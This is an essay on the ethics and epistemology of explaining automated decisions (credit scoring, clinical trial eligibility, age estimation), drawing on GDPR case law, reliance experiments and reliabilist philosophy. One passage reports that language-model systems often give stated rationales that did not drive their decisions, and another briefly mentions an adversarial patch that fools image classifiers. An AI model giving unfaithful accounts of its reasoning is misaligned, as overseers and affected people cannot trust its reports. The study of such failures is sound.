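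The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin says this is not generally true when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as prior offences or missed payments. In one of her examples, a model with three short rules based on age, sex and number of prior offences predicted re-arrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS did. The reply is stronger for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

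Now suppose that the lender replaces its card with a neural network that nobody can follow, and that the network also gives the applicant 54. Feature attribution is a way of dividing the gap between her score and some reference score among the facts about her. A popular method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out what a group of people earn together. Say the reference is a typical applicant, who has eight years in the same job, no missed payments and a score of 70. The lender feeds the network some invented applicants and finds that:

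- the typical applicant with only three years in the job scores 66;
- the typical applicant with one missed payment scores 64;
- the typical applicant with both scores 54, like the real one.

The short time in the job costs 4 points if the lender changes it first, and 10 if it changes the missed payment first. Its Shapley value is the average, a loss of 7. The missed payment costs 6 or 12 points, which averages to 9. Together the two values make up the whole gap of 16. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

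φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score of an applicant with the real applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. Twenty features have more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample of sets.

The result depends on the reference. If she is compared with a typical refused applicant, who may have missed several payments, her single missed payment could count in her favour. A Shapley value also doesn't measure what she would gain by changing something. The missed payment has a value of 9, but without it she would have scored 12 points more, at 66.

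A counterfactual explanation answers that question by giving the smallest change that would have reversed the verdict. If f is the lender's scoring rule and x is the real applicant, the task is to find the altered applicant x′ closest to x for whom f(x′) > 60. On the original card, two more years in the job would have given her 62 points, and a clean repayment record would have given her 69. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender weighs a year at work against a missed payment, and the data do not determine that. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended such explanations in 2018 because a company can produce them without opening its black box, by trying altered applications until one succeeds. But the applicant learns one way to get a loan and may learn nothing about the rest of the rule.

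### A system that records how it reached a decision

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any decision, but the stated reason may have played no part in the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, which is meant to prevent this. The system decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials.

VERDICT uses a language model only to read and write. The model turns a trial's entry requirements into logical conditions, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory value within some range, and searches the patient's record for the relevant values. The system marks each value as observed in the record, filled in under a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then computes whether the patient qualifies. A second solver finds the fewest values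 that would have to change to reverse that decision, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The language model then puts the result into ordinary English. If a trial excludes people with kidney disease and a patient's record does not mention her kidneys, the doctor might read that VERDICT assumed they were healthy, and could correct the assumption.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary language-model systems give their real reasons. They rewrote the records of patients these systems had rejected, removing the stated obstacles, and ran the systems again. The best system changed its decision in 65.0% of cases, and the worst in only 26.6%. These figures are rough, because a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the rewritten records valid. In VERDICT, the researchers can prove that removing the stated obstacles always reverses the decision. But their proof covers the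 logical version of the case, and the language model may have misread the record when producing it.

This transparency did not reduce accuracy. On 363 pairs of patients and trials with official human judgements, VERDICT reached an F1 score of 0.828, against 0.776 for the best rival that used the same language model. F1 combines the share of "eligible" verdicts that are right with the share of eligible patients found, and 1 is perfect. VERDICT also led by 0.900 to 0.884 on a second set of 552 pairs, but those labels came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges, and a clinician validated only a subset. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's to one rival's in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and to another's in 11 of 16, with two ties. That is thin evidence, and all the patient records were synthetic.

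VERDICT's answers differed from the official judgements on 59 of the 363 pairs. In 31 of these, it interpreted the requirements correctly but handled missing patient information differently from the benchmark's creators. Only 10 came from misreading the text. A recorded assumption is very useful to a doctor who can order a blood test to check it, but much less useful to an official who cannot check it.

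The researchers define accountability as a property of a decision, which people must be able to examine, justify and contest. In Bovens's sense of accountability, the hospital would still have to answer to somebody for the decision. VERDICT would give it a much better basis for its answer than a paragraph a language model wrote afterwards.

### The right to an explanation in European law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These include decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in its preamble, so lawyers disagreed about whether such a right existed.

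In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer, whom it calls CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract that cost €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. She could not tell from this why she had failed the assessment.

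A 2023 ruling had already stopped credit agencies from arguing that only their clients make decisions. The court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a customer, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Under the 2025 judgment, the company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. It cannot just send a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because most people would not understand either. Nor can it use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. According to the court, the main purpose of the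 explanation is to let people contest the decision.

A company can no longer withhold information from a customer just by claiming a trade secret. It must instead show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

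The Vienna court that referred the case worried that a company could give a false explanation. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the company had treated her as it claimed. The CJEU did not make this list a general requirement, but it let an authority or court examine confidential material, including other people's data.

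Even the expert's full list would have shown only whether the explanation matched the calculation. Dun & Bradstreet could comply fully with the judgment and still be wrong in predicting that CK was unlikely to pay €10 a month.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Defenders of explanation can reply that, even if a false verdict can come with a true explanation, people who see the reasons for a verdict are at least better at judging whether to believe it. Researchers have tested this on tasks with known answers, and the results so far mostly do not support it.

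In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with a language model's answers, some of them wrong. Adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but it also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Links to sources alone worked better, raising agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

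*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a program that was right for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which people did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications, which made them more willing to accept the program's advice whether it was right or wrong. People given the most information were right 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice.

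Explanations improved people's decisions overall in this experiment, but only because the program was usually right. Suppose explanations make people accept k more verdicts in every hundred, whether or not they are correct, and let a be the fraction of verdicts that are correct. On a yes-or-no question, people's accuracy then changes by k(2a − 1) percentage points. If k is 10, accuracy rises by 5 points when the program is right 75% of the time and falls by 2 points when it is right 40% of the time. A lender that cannot measure how often the program is right about the people it refuses therefore cannot tell whether persuasive explanations are making its staff's decisions better or worse.

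Experience with AI may help a little. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw a program's suggestion with an explanation in words, and could then switch. Among people with no experience of AI, 76.7% of those who had been wrong switched to a right suggestion, but 73.3% followed a wrong one. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Professional training does not reliably protect people, though. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased program that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

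People did much better when they could look at the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on a program's verdicts about factual claims. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open the two documents the program had based each verdict on, and all but three people opened at least one. They relied on 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Whether the program explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty, or gave just a verdict and a percentage made no measurable difference. Since everyone had access to the documents, the experiment does not prove that the documents helped, but the participants named them as their most useful source, and Kim and colleagues' randomised comparison also favours sources. No such documents exist for a verdict that people cannot check.

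These experiments are limited tests of the view. Most of the explanations were short passages arguing for an answer, and most participants were ordinary people doing a brief task. Experts who study an interpretable model at length may do better, like the researchers who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half.

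An explanation can expose an error if it includes something the reader can check. A borrower who reads that she missed a payment in March can produce a bank statement showing that she paid. She has no similar evidence against a forecast that she would have defaulted.

### Accounting for the system instead

Computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks that people who demand an explanation for every output are asking for the wrong thing. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose and somebody decided that it was good enough to use. A forum can ask for the grounds of that decision, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and what tests the system passed. It can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happens afterwards. None of this requires anyone to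 follow the calculations inside a neural network. If an organisation has not kept proper records, or cannot reproduce an output when it ought to be able to, Kroll blames the organisation, and he is willing to call some of these failures malpractice.

Kroll warns that a system will also produce explanations for its wrong answers, and that these may sound plausible. He expects people to give them extra weight because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The experiments with used cars and factual questions support much of this worry.

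He also points out that explanations of individual decisions can fail to show how a system treats a group. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Loomis could not have learned this from an explanation of his own score. Kroll notes that the disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. The designers chose that requirement, so a forum can ask them to defend it.

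Kroll's proposal is weak for uncheckable verdicts because he wants organisations to validate their systems against the real world, and here they lack the outcomes to do so. Still, a lender's records would show that this validation was missing. A regulator who asked why the lender trusts its classifier's refusals might learn that the lender had never tested them, and could hold it responsible for using the classifier anyway.

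Design documents and test results would do little to help the borrower herself if the missed payment on her file belonged to someone with the same name. Kroll accepts that explanations of particular outputs can support his approach, and in her case only an explanation of why she was refused would reveal the mistake.

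## The view that a good record is enough

People can recognise a friend across the street without being able to say how, and nobody tells them to withhold belief until they can. Reliabilists hold that the belief is justified because people are nearly always right about faces. A lender could likewise argue that if its neural network is usually right about who will repay, it has good reason to believe the network's predictions, whether or not anyone can explain the scores.

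Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, think that most people who use machine learning already treat a good record as enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher see a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch. Both identify it correctly, but only the expert is justified in her belief, because the novice is guessing. The expert couldn't say exactly what her brain did to identify the bird. Much the same is true of a network trained on millions of bird photographs, which may be right more often than she is.

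### The argument and its premises

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the general theory in 1979, and compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the theory, under the name computational reliabilism, to the opaque computer simulations that Humphreys described. On this view, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

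Goldman did not require people to know that their process is reliable. A woman with good eyesight is justified in believing that a door is closed even if she has never thought about how reliable eyesight is. Durán and Formanek ask for more. In their version a scientist may rely on a simulation without following its steps, but if she says that some test shows it to be reliable, she must have reasons for trusting the test. This addition makes the view far more useful for accountability, since a lender cannot defend itself to an ombudsman with a reliability that nobody has established. For a classifier, the argument then runs:

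1. If a process usually gives true answers in cases of a certain kind, people are justified in believing its answer in a case of that kind, even if they cannot follow the process.
2. This classifier usually gives true answers in cases of this kind.
3. The people who rely on it have good evidence of its success rate.
4. They are therefore justified in believing its verdict, and can show others that they are.

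Uncheckable verdicts threaten only premise 3, that a success rate can be known. A classifier might be right about 95% of refused borrowers without anyone being able to find out.

### Where evidence of reliability comes from

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence and regard verification and validation as the strongest. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. A lender can verify a refusal but cannot validate it, because the lender never observes whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

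Scientists can also build several models with different structures and see whether they agree, which is called robustness analysis. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model had 5 to 10% more of the population falling ill. A result that holds under such different assumptions is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. Researchers can compare classifiers in this way without knowing any true answers, as with the ten models of recovery after cardiac arrest. Those models disagreed badly on a fifth of the patients with unknown outcomes, which is a good reason to distrust them on those patients. Agreement would have been weaker evidence in their favour, since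 models that learn from the same labels may share mistakes.

A third source is the history of the methods that went into the program. If a technique has worked before, that is some reason to trust programs that use it, and programmers learn from failures what to avoid. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software led to radiation overdoses. But Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked well in one field may be unreliable in another.

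The last source is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions and decide what range of results to accept. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak source, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they also say that climate scientists have to rely on it more than on validation, because data are scarce. Users of uncheckable verdicts are in a similar position, but if a classifier learned from experts' labels, those experts' approval of its verdicts is hardly independent evidence that the verdicts are right.

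In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the view to medicine. They argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose it recommends. They also object to the demand for transparency. If a hospital adds a second program that explains the first with a heat map, the staff need a reason to believe the heat map, and the second program may be just as hard to follow. This objection, like Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards, has much less force against a points card.

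On this view, a high score does not make a classifier reliable. Durán discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. They had more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no criminal convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of cases correctly, but AUC measures how well a program ranks cases, not how many it gets right. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the first result did not come from memorising the photographs.

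Durán still calls the network unreliable. Whether somebody is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang had no grounds for thinking the curve of a mouth bears on it. So besides technical performance, he looks at evidence of how well the program fits established scientific knowledge and practice, and of whether its results survive debate and attempts at replication. He also defines reliability as a tendency to give true answers over an appropriate range of cases, and a track record alone does not establish that tendency.

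This lets people who hold the view avoid endorsing the face classifier, but it brings the view closer to its rival. If a score of 0.954 is not enough, somebody has to explain why the inputs should bear on the answer at all. The reasons concern faces and crime, so nobody has to examine the network's inner workings to give them. But they are still reasons, and a person whom the network classified as a criminal could fairly demand to hear them.

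### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has always relied on treatments with a good record, even when no one could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Aristotle observed that experienced people who lack theory often do better than people who know only the theory.

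London argues that medical theories have often been less trustworthy than trials. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a hospital risks its patients' health if it chooses a less accurate program because people can understand it.

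This is a strong argument against rejecting a well-tested diagnostic program merely because it is opaque. But it depends on outcomes that people could observe. Patients could say whether aspirin had relieved their pain, and a randomised trial compares patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. The breast cancer example also shows that experience is weak evidence without such a comparison. Before the trials, surgeons had performed the drastic operation for decades and could point to patients who survived it, but they did not know how those patients would have done with a smaller one. Similarly, a lender that has refused thousands of people does not know how many of them would have repaid.

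A good record also justifies only a belief, and people need more than that to justify an action, as Durán and Jongsma accept. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. For the sake of safety, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The program's record does not show which they should do. Smart and colleagues likewise argue that when a classifier's output has moral consequences, people need human procedures that justify acting on it. Durán also cites Humphreys's worry that errors too rare to affect a success rate can be serious enough to make a process unfit for use.

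### The double-standard argument

Some reliabilists' best evidence concerns people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly from overestimating how transparent people can be. Hill opposes this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reducing it to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Somebody could accept the first premise and reject the second, because people and programs might both be too opaque.

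People are also inconsistent. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, sent the same 20 case files to about 50 federal judges and asked what sentences they would impose. In one extortion case the harshest answer was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years in prison. The judges saw only the files, not the defendants, so their real sentences might have differed by more or by less. There is no correct sentence that would show which judge was right, but a defendant could reasonably object that 17 years of his life may depend on which judge he gets.

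When a question has a true answer, disagreement between officials sets a minimum error rate. If two officials give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about 30 applicants in every 100, one of them is wrong about each of those 30, so their average error rate is at least 15%. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same file avoids this inconsistency, but it may be wrong about the same kind of applicant every time.

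London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. If so, a person who insists on a human decision may be choosing a worse one, but that conclusion again needs evidence about accuracy. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on researchers who argue against holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to higher standards of transparency than people. It calls "yet more accurate" an important qualification, which needs supporting evidence in each field.

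The main reply to the double-standard argument is that people offer more than transparency. A lawyer can question an official, an employer can discipline her, and an applicant can ask her to reconsider, even if she lacks perfect insight into how she decides. The prospect of a reprimand may still make her more careful. She can also consider facts that nobody planned for, such as an applicant missing a payment because of a hospital stay. Smart and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot adjust its prediction for unexpected circumstances unless somebody retrains it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

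Reliabilists have a fair answer to part of this objection. An investigator can test a classifier in ways that she couldn't test a judge. She can run it on the same file with only the applicant's sex changed, and repeat this for 10,000 files, whereas a judge who saw the same file twice would remember it. The classifier's owner can also still be disciplined. But a program alone cannot reconsider its verdicts, so a lender that wants to keep that ability needs an employee with the authority to overrule the program.

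### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque instrument

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks that reliabilists have left out trust, which science depends on. Scientists often use work from other fields that they lack the expertise to check. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) accepts the common view that they can do this responsibly only because they trust the colleagues who did the work. She distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber relies on a rope, which may break, but she can trust only someone who is capable of betraying her and who can take responsibility for what he does.

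Instruments used to fit this picture easily. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts its designers and builders, who understand it and can answer for it. According to Koskinen, nobody fully understands how an opaque neural network works, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it. She describes an attack in which researchers designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and put in a scene. The patch made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. It is not entirely clear why the attack works. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs, but objects that the two do not distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible.

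Durán and Jongsma had already compared medical AI with MRI scanners. Doctors cannot fully explain how a scanner works, yet they understand and control it well enough to be responsible for using it, including for mistakes it causes. The comparison does not fully answer Koskinen's point, because engineers do understand the scanner. A better reliabilist reply is that people can take responsibility for something without understanding all of it. A drug company that sells lithium can answer for how it tested the drug, what it told doctors about the side effects, and why it thought the benefits were worth the risk. Kroll's argument for holding organisations accountable for their software relies on the same idea.

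Koskinen could accept all this and still object that nobody can vouch for the particular way the network reaches its results. How much that matters depends on the tests. The drug company's defence consists largely of trial results. A border agency that uses a program to estimate the ages of people without papers can also name an official responsible for the program, but that official has no results showing how often it is wrong about such people.

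### Reliable for whom?

Suppose that the agency did test its program, which decides whether a young person is over or under 18, on 1,000 people with birth certificates. It was right about 950 of them, or 95%. An official now uses it on a girl who has no papers. She comes from the second of two regions in the test, whose results were as follows:

| People tested | Number | Program was right | Success rate |
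|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| First region | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Second region | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| Second region, photographed in good light | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Second region, photographed in poor light | 40 | 11 | 27.5% |

The program is right about 95% of all the people tested, so it seems 95% reliable for the girl. But she comes from the second region, and it is right about only 68% of the people from there. Within that group, it is right about 95% of those photographed in good light and 27.5% of those photographed in poor light. If the official photographed her in poor light, he would do better to believe the opposite of what the program tells him, although the 27.5% comes from only 40 people and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 43%. He could keep adding facts about her, such as her height or an illness, until she is the only person left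 in the group. The program's success rate for that group is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every person belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the rates do not show which group to use. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a version of it, the generality problem, against reliabilism in 1998. Durán's definition of reliability refers to an appropriate range of cases but leaves open who decides what is appropriate. The problem also arises in practice. Durán and Jongsma say that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

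A sensible reliabilist would use the narrowest group with enough tested cases, and would narrow it further whenever a known fact changes the success rate. Doctors do something similar when they adjust a general prognosis for a patient's age. The agency may use the overall rate of 95% to estimate how many mistakes it will make among people like those it tested, but it should not offer the girl that figure as evidence about her own case when it knows that the rate for her region is 68%. This approach cannot help with differences that nobody recorded. Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. This works well over ponds, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. A dragonfly cannot tell oil from water, and an official may be similarly unable to tell where the program is unreliable if people without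 papers differ from people with them in some way that affects it.

### What the view needs when nobody can check

Suppose a lender's network assesses 1,000 applicants and accepts 600, of whom 570 repay. The lender can truthfully say that 95% of its acceptances were right. But anywhere from none to all of the 400 refusals may have been right, so the network's overall success rate could be anything from 57% to 97%. The 95% gives a refused applicant no reason to trust the network's decision about her, because it covers only the applicants the network accepted.

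To defend its refusals by their record, the lender must either estimate their error rate without seeing the outcomes or show that the network's accuracy on accepted borrowers also holds for refused ones. It must do this for groups narrow enough to be relevant to the person who complains. Claiming only that the network does better than the loan officers it replaced would mean comparing two unknown error rates, because the officers' refusals were just as uncheckable. Agreement between different models and approval by experts may give some support, but much less than a tested success rate would. If the lender has no better evidence, a consistent reliabilist should conclude that it cannot show its refusals are justified, even if most of them are right.

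## The view that learned scores remove the public reasons for selecting people

Some sociologists think that people can accept losing a loan, a job or a university place only if they can know the rules of selection and argue about them. A learned score replaces those rules with a forecast. However accurate the forecast is, a refused applicant has no shared reasons to appeal to when she complains. These sociologists would therefore object to how a lender chose even if it could prove that 95% of its refusals were right, though that proof would satisfy a reliabilist.

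The view comes from French sociology. Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot argued in *On Justification* (1991) that people who defend or attack a decision draw on a limited set of principles. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) lists these as the market, inspiration, efficiency, loyalty, fame and the civic. When a firm chooses whom to promote, one manager may favour the most productive candidate and another the one who has stayed for 20 years. They disagree, but each can see that the other has given a reason.

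### An exam and what it leaves out

The baccalaureate, which French students take at the end of secondary school and need for higher education, is a good example of what Boltanski calls a reality test. The Ministry of Education sets the same questions for everyone and keeps the exam papers anonymous, and graders may judge only the answers.

A student who fails an exam can complain in two ways. She can say that a grader added up her marks wrongly, or that managers' children pass more often than labourers' children. Or she can say that a few hours of writing cannot show how she nursed her father through the winter and taught herself to repair engines. Boltanski's distinction between reality and the world separates these complaints. Reality is the social order that institutions keep stable through their tests and categories, such as "graduate" or "single mother". The world is "everything that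 is the case", including what no institution records. The first complaint uses categories that the ministry recognises, while in the second she argues that the exam leaves out too much of her life to be fair.

An exam verdict is also fairly easy to check, because another examiner can compare the script with the marking scheme. It doesn't depend on a forecast, since a student with enough marks has passed even if she later does badly at university. If the ministry replaced the exam with a classifier and admitted the students predicted to do well, nobody could check the classifier's verdicts on the students it rejected.

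### Four kinds of test

Cardon and John-Mathews (2021), in *The displacement of reality tests*, use Boltanski's distinction to explain why organisations are turning to learned scores. They argue that people keep criticising selection for leaving out too much of the world, and that organisations respond by taking in more information. Dominique Cardon is a sociologist, and Jean-Marie John-Mathews studies the ethics of AI. They describe four kinds of test:

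| Test | What counts as evidence | Example | Common criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the candidate does on the day | A written exam or a driving test | Equal treatment on the day hides unequal advantages |
| Form | Membership of official categories | A welfare benefit | The categories are crude and fit some people badly |
| File | A collection of documents, often followed by an interview | A job application | The judges rely on impressions, and may be prejudiced |
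| Continuous | Traces of everyday behaviour | A credit score based on phone records | Nobody can say what the traces have to do with the decision |

Performance tests, which reward merit, developed alongside form tests, which protect rights. Form tests are easy to justify when the rule is simple, but simple rules fit some people badly. For example, the university Sciences Po has a separate admissions route for students from schools in poor areas. It chose to select by school location because it did not want to select by parents' income or occupation. Middle-class students at those schools can therefore take places that Sciences Po meant for others.

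An organisation can answer such complaints by adding criteria, but this makes its decisions harder to justify. Suppose a town gives single mothers priority for childcare. Most parents will understand the reason, even if they dislike the rule. Other parents then object that the rule ignores large families, so the town introduces a score. In an example invented by Cardon and John-Mathews, an application needs more than 20 points. It gets 5 for each child, 10 if the mother is single and 3 for taxable income. If these were the only criteria and both families had taxable income, a single mother with one child would score 18 and get no place, while a couple with four children would score 23 and get one. The single mother can follow the sum, but she may not see why being single should be worth as much as two children. The town can only point to the total, and parents may begin to suspect favouritism.

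Rudin would probably approve of this score, because people can follow the whole rule. Cardon and John-Mathews think the score is already harder to defend than the rule it replaced. If they are right, even a fully transparent score can lack the kind of reason people look for.

File tests let candidates include material that doesn't fit a standard form, such as their travels or a letter about why they want the job. Committees cannot turn all of this into comparable variables, so they judge partly by impression. A rejected candidate can then object that the committee weighed things arbitrarily, or that its members preferred people like themselves. Machine learning appeals to organisations facing these objections because it offers a statistical probability in place of an unstable human judgement.

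### The space between the data and the decision

*The displacement of reality tests* borrows a distinction between three "spaces" from machine learning textbooks. The observed space contains the data about the candidates, and the decision space contains the results. The designer imagines a hypothesis space between them, containing the qualities that ought to determine the result. For example, a firm may want to hire people who are intelligent, motivated and competent. The data doesn't record motivation directly, so the designer has to look for something in it that approximates motivation, such as finishing a long evening course.

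The firm's public reason belongs to this middle space. The firm can tell a rejected candidate that it hired someone more motivated, and she can reply that taking the evening course mainly shows who could afford the fees. Researchers caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia model in the same way, by asking whether the rule made medical sense.

Cardon and John-Mathews compare two datasets that researchers have used to predict whether borrowers will repay. The older one, from Germany, describes 1,000 past applicants with 20 variables, such as credit history and the purpose of the loan. It classes 700 applicants as good risks and 300 as bad. The employment variable has five values, from unemployed to highly qualified.

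The newer dataset, which Lu, Zhang and Li used in 2019, records what people did. It includes the time, price and recipient of their online orders, their calls and app use, and the routes their phones tracked by GPS. It also includes their posts on the social network Weibo and the "likes" they received. With the German data, a lender can explain that people in skilled jobs are more likely to keep earning. Nobody has a similar explanation for why the hour at which someone orders shampoo should matter, even if it helps to predict default.

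As such traces replace variables, the designer can no longer project meaningful qualities into the middle space. Only the target remains, which is the outcome the model learned to predict. The lender can still say that it lends to people who are likely to repay, but it cannot say what makes this applicant unlikely to repay. Cardon and John-Mathews, citing Louise Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics*, therefore think it more important to examine how a model optimises its target than to ask for transparency.

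A target is still a kind of reason, and people can argue about it. If a firm selects salespeople by the sales it expects from them in five years, a candidate may object that this rewards pushiness. But the firm chose one measure of success before it met her, and the model ranks everyone by that measure. Cardon and John-Mathews cite the sociologist Marion Fourcade's contrast between evaluations that rank people in a single order and evaluations that preserve differences of kind. The managers who disagreed about productivity and loyalty could each make their case, whereas a model trained on sales will count loyalty only if it helps to predict sales.

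The choice of target can greatly change the results. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) studied an AI hiring platform and trained a separate model for each of three firms. The average correlation between the firms' models was −0.084, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relationship. When the researchers randomly shuffled the firms' labels 500 times, retraining the models each time, the average correlation rose to 0.255, and no shuffle gave a figure as low as the real one. The disagreement therefore came from real differences between the firms' data, and a candidate who did badly with one firm's model could easily do well with another's. A firm that justifies a rejection by citing its model's target has to explain why its idea of a good employee is the right one.

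Models are also being trained to predict outcomes further in the future. The simplest predict whether a candidate will pass, but newer ones predict how long a patient will live in good health after a heart transplant, or whether a ship will have an accident. The predicted outcome may then be the only reason the organisation can give, and it has not happened yet. If a lender could name a quality the applicant lacked, she could at least dispute that now.

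### Unfairness without shared categories

People need categories to show that a test treats a group unfairly. Suppose 400 children of managers and 600 children of labourers take an exam, and 75% of the managers' children pass but only 45% of the labourers' children do. The labourers' children can now point to a gap that none of them could have seen from her own result. But somebody had to record the parents' occupations, and people had to agree on who counts as a manager. Cardon and John-Mathews cite the historian Theodore Porter, who showed that disadvantaged groups were already using statistics like these against the social order in the late nineteenth century.

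In a companion article, John-Mathews and Cardon (2022) describe how people now denounce these categories as rigid, abstract conventions that cannot capture an individual life. A patient does not want doctors to see only her disease, and a worker may not feel that her official occupation describes her. Records of behaviour seem to offer an alternative because they track what each person does without first assigning her to a group.

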